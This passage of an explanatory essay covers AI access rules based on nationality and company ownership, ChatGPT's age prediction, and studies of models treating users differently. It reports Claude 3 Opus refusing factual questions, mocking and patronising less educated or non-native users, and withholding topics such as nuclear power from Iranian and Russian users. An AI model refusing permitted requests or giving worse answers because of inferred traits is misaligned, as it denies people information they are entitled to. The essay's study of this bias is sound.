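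The policy gives little support for this. ConductAtlas's comparison of the old and new versions shows that Anthropic published the new one on 8 June, four days before the order. Under the relevant clause, Anthropic may ask users "to verify your age or identity" in certain circumstances. The clause covers images of identity documents and the information on them, so Anthropic could have collected the nationality shown on a passport. But it does not mention citizenship or immigration status, or make access to any model depend on them.

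According to Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, the policy changes applied only to consumer accounts, so they would not have solved the problem for business customers. An Anthropic engineer quoted in Gizmodo's *Anthropic’s New ID Checks for Claude Won’t Save Fable 5* said the terms were "unrelated to the Fable or Mythos rollout". Anthropic had already announced checks for under-age users in December 2025 and document checks in April 2026. The new policy took effect on 8 July, a week after Fable 5 had returned for users of all nationalities.

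### Anthropic's own exclusion of Chinese companies

Anthropic objected to the June order, but it has long excluded people on related grounds. It offers Claude only in countries on a published list, which does not include China. In September 2025 it extended the exclusion to companies anywhere that are more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in unsupported regions.

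Anthropic gave two main reasons when it announced the change. The first was that governments such as China's can legally force companies to share data or help intelligence services, even through subsidiaries abroad and against their employees' wishes. The second was that these companies could use Claude to improve competing models, including by distillation.

The 50% line is easy to apply when one company owns another directly, but harder to apply to a chain of owners. Suppose a Chinese company owns 80% of a Dutch holding company, which owns 60% of a Spanish software firm. Multiplying the shares gives the Chinese company 48% of the Spanish firm, below the line. But the Chinese company controls the Dutch one, which controls the Spanish one, so a rule based on control would count the full 60%. The US Treasury counts ownership the second way for companies owned by people under sanctions. Anthropic's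 announcement referred to control as well as ownership, which suggests the same answer, but it gave no formula.

As written, the rule covers Volvo Cars, a Swedish carmaker in which the Chinese company Geely holds a large majority. Most of Volvo's employees, such as an engineer in Gothenburg who wants help with brake software, pose no obvious threat. Anthropic deliberately accepted blocking them because it thinks the Chinese government could put pressure on the whole company.

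### Nationality, location and ownership compared

The June order excludes people by nationality, while Anthropic's own rules go by location and company ownership. A Chinese citizen who works for an American company in San Francisco meets Anthropic's rules, but the order excludes them. The order doesn't exclude an American who works for a Chinese-owned company there, but Anthropic's ownership rule does when they are at work.

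| Test | What the provider has to check | Harmless people it excludes | Misuse it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nationality | Every user's citizenship or immigration status | A British programmer, or a Canadian employee of a US company | American criminals, and foreign agents who use an American's account |
| Location | Internet addresses, phone numbers and payment details | A student in Beijing, or an American visiting China | Anyone with a VPN or a reseller's account |
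| Ownership | Shareholders at each step of the chain | Swedish employees of a Chinese-owned carmaker | Companies that hide their owners or use accounts in individuals' names |

None of the three is much evidence of whether someone plans a cyberattack. Suppose a service has 10 million users, 8 million of them foreign, and 1,000 attackers, 900 of them foreign. Foreign users would be more than twice as likely as Americans to be attackers, but excluding them would shut out nearly 8,900 harmless people for every attacker and leave 100 attackers on the service. A foreign intelligence service could also recruit an American or steal an American's account, so the exclusion would be least effective against the attackers the export rule was written for.

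The tests are more useful against pressure from a foreign government. Location matters because the authorities can reach people and equipment inside their own country. Nationality matters in some cases, since China's 2017 intelligence law requires citizens as well as organisations to support intelligence work, and a citizen abroad may have family at home. These risks are an argument for extra care with access to a model's weights, but they do not justify excluding Britons and Canadians.

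Excluding companies by ownership fits Anthropic's stated fears best, because a parent company can order its subsidiary to hand over data or collect answers for training. It also doesn't exclude Chinese citizens at other companies. But a company with a 49% Chinese shareholder may be under almost as much pressure as one with 51%, and only the second is clearly excluded. Good conduct also doesn't exempt an honest subsidiary, because the rule is based on what its owner's government could force it to do.

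## Guessing who the user is: age prediction and user profiles

A provider can check nationality and ownership against passports and company records. OpenAI has less evidence of a ChatGPT user's age, because a 14-year-old can type in a false date of birth. Since January 2026 it has therefore estimated users' ages from how they use the service. Accounts that seem to belong to someone under 18 get stricter safeguards, even if their owners have broken no rules.

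### How ChatGPT estimates age

OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) mentions four signals: how long the account has existed, the times of day when the user is active, their patterns of use over time and the age they gave. OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* adds the general topics the user talks about. Some of these signals are rough proxies, like the postcodes in the Dutch example. For example, a nurse on night shifts and a teenager who stays up late may use ChatGPT at the same hours.

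If the system estimates that a user is under 18, it moves the account to a restricted version. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), this version reduces graphic violence, sexual or romantic role play, dangerous challenges and content that promotes extreme dieting, steers homework questions towards step-by-step help, and shows no advertisements. OpenAI says it also uses the restricted version when it is not confident about someone's age. Estimates can change, so an account that has had the adult version for years can still be moved to the restricted one.

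The user gets an email and a prompt to verify their age. Persona, which also checks security researchers, asks for a live selfie, a government ID or both, depending on the country. According to OpenAI, Persona deletes these within seven days and gives OpenAI only a date of birth or an age estimate. OpenAI then stops predicting that person's age. Adults who don't want OpenAI to analyse their habits for this purpose can instead show Persona their face or documents, or email an objection.

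In January, OpenAI promised that adults misjudged as minors would always have a "fast, simple way" to restore full access. But according to its help page, adults whose accounts were moved from the adult version can verify their age at any time, while others have to check whether their account offers the option, and some accounts don't.

A selfie also works much better for some adults than for others. Rescorla, Arnao and Cooper explain in *Age Assurance Online* (2026) that software can't reliably tell a face just above an age limit from one just below it. A service that wants to keep minors out therefore has to reject everyone who doesn't look clearly older. In the following invented example, the software's estimates follow a bell curve around the true age with a standard deviation of three years.

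| Estimated age needed to pass | 17-year-olds who pass | 19-year-olds who pass | 30-year-olds who pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 37% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 21 | 9% | 25% | 99.9% |
| 24 | 1% | 5% | 98% |

A strict selfie check barely affects 30-year-olds, but it makes nearly every 19-year-old find an identity document. It also may not stop a determined teenager. Rescorla and colleagues describe someone who passed a face check on the chat service Discord by showing it a video game character that could change its expression on command.

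### Errors in both directions

OpenAI's launch announcement gave no error rates. The best-known figure comes from a March 2026 Wall Street Journal story about a planned version of ChatGPT that would write erotica for adults. Keegan's *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI* summarises the story as saying that the system classified minors as adults about 12% of the time. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* adds that this was the rate "at one point", so it may have changed since. OpenAI's advisers on wellbeing unanimously opposed the planned version, and the company postponed it in March.

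Nobody has published how often the system mistakes adults for minors. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that this happened to more than a few paying adults, but complaints can't show how common the error is.

Even a low error rate would affect many people. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* reports that about 100 million under-18s use ChatGPT each week, and OpenAI claimed more than a billion total weekly users by September. Suppose there are 900 million adults and 100 million minors, and the system correctly identifies 88% of the minors.

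| Adults whom the system takes for minors | Number of adults restricted | Adults' share of restricted accounts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 million | 9% |
| 5% | 45 million | 34% |
| 10% | 90 million | 51% |

The system would also miss 12 million minors. The real number is probably lower, because teenagers who give their true age get the restricted version regardless of their predicted age. But for the same reason, adults would make up a larger share of the accounts that OpenAI restricts based on predicted age.

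Tests by the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the US non-profit Common Sense Media, suggest that the system misses many minors who use new accounts. *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026) describes how testers at the institute registered accounts as adults and then behaved like children. Over a week, they sent roughly 1,000 prompts about starting puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework. No account moved to the teen version. The testers then wrote repeatedly that they were 13. ChatGPT replied with remarks about what people are like at that age, but the accounts stayed on the adult version.

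These results don't contradict the 12% figure, which may describe accounts with a longer history. The testers may also have resembled adults in other ways, such as the times of day they were active. But OpenAI has very little information about a week-old account, and its own rule is that doubtful cases should get the safer version. In practice, ChatGPT seems to accept an adult date of birth until it has strong evidence against it. Rescorla and colleagues report that YouTube does the same, and point out that every system based on behaviour has this weakness with new users. A teenager whom the system does identify may be able to avoid the safer version by opening another account.

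OpenAI is also much more likely to hear from adults wrongly given the teen version than from teenagers wrongly given the adult version, who usually have little reason to complain. Teenagers can correct the mistake by selecting "I'm under 18" and verifying their age, but few are likely to volunteer for more restrictions. If OpenAI adjusted the system mainly in response to complaints, it would gradually miss more minors.

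### Protecting teenagers without checking everyone

The argument for guessing is that OpenAI would otherwise have to believe whatever age people typed or demand documents from everyone. Engadget's *OpenAI is launching age prediction for ChatGPT accounts* reports that the company began to consider automatic restrictions only after a lawsuit over the death of a teenager who allegedly used ChatGPT to plan his suicide. According to Fowler, by October 2026 the company faced at least a dozen lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had fuelled users' delusions and contributed to self-harm or suicide. An adult mistaken for a minor, by contrast, keeps the account and can still use it for most purposes, so OpenAI can reasonably accept quite a few false positives.

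But this only makes sense if the teen version is safer, and the evidence for that is mixed. For its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, the Youth AI Safety Institute sent the same prompts from teenagers' accounts before and after OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens in August. Afterwards, the chatbot refused sexual role play and more often encouraged users to talk to a trusted adult. However, where clinical reviewers thought an answer should include a crisis resource, the share that named a hotline fell from 33% to 23%. The chatbot also became less likely to point users to a particular kind of professional, such as a doctor or therapist, with the rate dropping to 58% from 68%. The institute discloses that AI companies provide some of its funding, but says it controls its own findings.

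Adults in crisis need a hotline too, so OpenAI could make ChatGPT offer one to everyone who seems to be in danger. A wrong guess about age would then matter much less. Predicting age is more useful for material that many adults want and teenagers shouldn't have, such as sexual role play, because a uniform policy would have to allow or deny it to everyone.

Privacy groups object to the checks themselves. EFF (2026), a US digital rights organisation, argues that laws requiring age checks create surveillance and censorship that put adults and young people at risk. In a separate statement on AI tools, EFF adds that age gates threaten people's ability to find information without having their identity tracked. EFF is criticising legal mandates, and OpenAI's system is milder than many of those because an adult who refuses to verify can keep using the restricted version. But a novelist who wants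 help with a gory scene may first have to show Persona their face or passport.

Some people would rather give up access than prove their age. TechRadar quotes one user who threatened to cancel their subscription and delete their account if OpenAI asked for a selfie. Rescorla and colleagues cite a British poll in which less than 15% of adults said they would be likely to show any proof of age to visit a pornography site. People are probably more willing to prove their age to use a chatbot, but successful appeals will still undercount the mistakes, as with Anthropic's bans.

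Age prediction also gives a company a reason to keep records of behaviour that it might otherwise delete. Outsiders don't know enough about what companies store for this purpose, or for how long, to tell whether companies are keeping more records as a result.

Anthropic instead requires users of its Claude chat app to be at least 18 and has them confirm this when they sign up. In December 2025 it said that classifiers flag conversations in which users say they are younger, and that it closes accounts after confirming that they belong to minors. It was also developing a classifier for subtler signs of age. Since Anthropic has no teen version, an adult it mistakes for a minor loses the whole account. It therefore needs better evidence than OpenAI does before it acts. A direct statement of age is fairly good evidence, but it can mislead if a parent has pasted in a child's question or a writer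 is drafting dialogue.

### Models that treat users differently without a rule

OpenAI decided to treat teenagers differently. A language model can also pick up clues about a user and change its answers in ways nobody intended.

Li, Chen and Saphra reported an early case in *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans* (2024). They gave GPT-3.5, a model OpenAI has long since replaced, a short biography of an invented user before each request. The model refused requests for censored or illegal information more often when the biography described someone younger, female or Asian American. It also tended to refuse to argue for political positions the user would probably dislike. The user's favourite American football team affected refusals too, apparently because the model inferred the user's politics from it.

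Refusing to answer a school science question is much harder to defend than refusing a request for illegal information, which may be right whoever asks. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) tested three models on 1,000 science exam questions and 817 questions about common misconceptions, all multiple choice with a known right answer. They put a short biography before each question, varying the user's education, command of English and country, and also asked the questions with no biography as a control.

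The table shows how often each model declined to choose an answer.

| Model | No biography | Less educated, non-native English speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 3.61% | Almost 11% |
| GPT-4 | 0.19% | 0.03% |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.95% | 1.83% |

Only Claude refused these users more often. Poole-Dayan and colleagues read the refusals and found condescending, patronising or mocking language in about 44% of Claude's responses to less educated users, compared with less than 1% for highly educated users. Claude sometimes imitated broken English. With less educated users from Iran or Russia, it also refused to discuss certain topics, including nuclear power, anatomy and the September 11 attacks, although it answered the same questions correctly for other people.

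On the questions about misconceptions, all three models were significantly less accurate for less educated users and for non-native speakers. On the science questions, the drop was clearest for Claude, while GPT-4's drop for less educated users was not statistically significant. Accuracy fell most for users who were both less educated and non-native speakers.

Country alone mattered less. Among highly educated users, GPT-4 and Llama 3 performed essentially the same for Americans, Iranians and Chinese. Claude did worse for Iranians on both sets of questions, but better for both Chinese users than with no biography. This doesn't look like a general bias against foreigners, and someone who tested only Chinese users would have missed the problem.

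The study probably exaggerates what real users experienced. A language model wrote many of the biographies, which the researchers acknowledge tend towards caricature, and few people describe their lives before asking a quiz question. The models are also more than two years old, so the figures are weak evidence of how often today's models do this.

But people can reveal their background without describing it. In tests by Kim and colleagues, the image filter wrongly flagged harmless prompts more often when they were written in some English dialects, even though it had no user biographies. People who write in dialect haven't chosen to tell the filter anything about themselves, and they can avoid the extra flags only by changing how they write.

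### When the same answer is unsafe for some people

The safe answer to a question can depend on who asks it, even though these experiments seem to support giving everyone the same answer. For example, skipping breakfast and lunch to lose weight may be harmless for a healthy adult, but it could cause dangerously low blood sugar in someone who takes insulin or set back someone recovering from an eating disorder.

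In *Safe for Whom?* (2025), Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues tried to measure this problem. They collected about 2,700 Reddit posts on health and personal finance and used language models to turn them into general questions. They kept six questions for each of eight themes, such as managing debt.

Next, they recruited people who had worked in healthcare or financial advice to invent clients of low, medium and high vulnerability. A highly vulnerable client had several problems at once, such as a low income, a chronic illness and little social support. Each profile covered 14 facts, and the researchers kept three profiles for each combination of theme and vulnerability level, or 72 in all.

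GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered the questions without any user profile. OpenAI's o3 then rated the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, first for a generic user and then for the person described in a profile. The answer was the same both times, so any difference between the two ratings came from the information o3 was given about the user.

| User's vulnerability | Rating without the profile | Rating with the profile |
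|---|---|---|
| Low | 5 (safe) | 5 to 6 |
| Medium, finance | About 5 | About the same |
| Medium, health | 5 | 4 (moderately safe) |
| High | 5 | 3 (somewhat unsafe) |

All three models showed the same pattern. A company that tested its answers only on a generic user would conclude that the answers were safe and overlook the people they were most likely to harm.

Having users say more about themselves helped only partly in a second experiment by Kempermann and colleagues. They added one, three or five facts from the profile to each question, starting either with the facts that professionals ranked as most relevant to safe advice or with those that ordinary users said they were most likely to mention. For highly vulnerable users, the rating rose from 3 to almost 4 but remained about a point below the rating from an evaluator who had not seen the profile. The order made no significant difference,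 because the two groups had mostly chosen the same facts. For health questions, their lists of five shared an average of 4.5 facts.

So context helped but did not close the gap. This may be partly because the model was given at most five of the 14 facts the evaluator had, and its answers could hardly allow for an illness, for example, that was not mentioned.

The study's main weakness is that the researchers did not check o3's ratings against those of doctors or financial advisers. o3 may have rated answers lower because a profile sounded sad, whether or not the advice was dangerous for that person. Adding a profile did not by itself lower the ratings, since those for people of low vulnerability stayed the same or rose. The direction of the effect is therefore credible, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

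The two studies are compatible. Poole-Dayan and colleagues measured whether models answered factual questions correctly, and the correct answers don't depend on the user's schooling. Kempermann and colleagues measured whether advice suited the person who received it, which can depend on personal details. For example, whether fasting is safe for someone depends on their medication.

### Protection and withholding

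Treating users differently is easiest to justify when a user's circumstances change the risk and the model adds something to its answer. If a model explaining fasting includes a warning about low blood sugar, a user who doesn't take insulin loses a few seconds reading it. Refusing to explain fasting would deny that user the information they asked for. A user who does take insulin may be even worse off after a refusal, because they may fast anyway without having seen the warning.

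A model can often protect vulnerable users without identifying them. Under a uniform policy, it can tell everyone that people on insulin should speak to a doctor before skipping meals. It can also ask a question before it answers. Warnings work less well when the danger comes from a combination of problems, as in Kempermann's most vulnerable profiles, because an answer that covered every combination would be too long to read.

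Claude's refusals in 2024 could look like attempts to protect users. In one, the model told a user that a question seemed "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village" and that it didn't want to mislead them. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suspect that training had discouraged models from answering people they might misinform. But the model answered the same question correctly for other users, so the refusal withheld a fact from this user without protecting them. If the vocabulary was too difficult, the model could have explained it.

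It also matters whether the user volunteered the information, and whether the model uses it as the user intended. Someone who mentions their insulin in a question about fasting plainly wants the answer to allow for it. Someone who says their first language is Persian may want the model to avoid idioms, but they aren't asking it to refuse questions about nuclear power.

Memory features make this harder to control. ChatGPT can store details from one conversation and use them in later ones, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues worried that this would lead to worse answers for people who already got poor ones. A user who mentions leaving school at 15 while asking for help with a job application probably doesn't expect the remark to affect the answer to a medical question six months later.

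A provider can't believe everything users say about themselves, because some will lie to get looser safeguards. A teenager might claim to be 30, or an attacker might claim to be a penetration tester. But few adults have any reason to pretend to be 13. OpenAI could therefore require proof from users who want fewer restrictions and believe most users whose statements call for more. The institute's testers found that ChatGPT did nearly the reverse. It accepted an adult date of birth without proof, then did not act on repeated statements that the user was a child.

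Using an inference about a user is harder to defend than using a fact they volunteered, because they may not know the system has made the inference. OpenAI's age prediction does fairly well here. The company notifies people when it moves their accounts to the teen version, shows the age category in the settings and gives many of them a way to correct it. Users get no such notice when their spelling leads a model to give them simpler or less accurate answers. They see only their own answers, which may look normal, so the provider has to look for differences by sending the same questions under many profiles and comparing the results.
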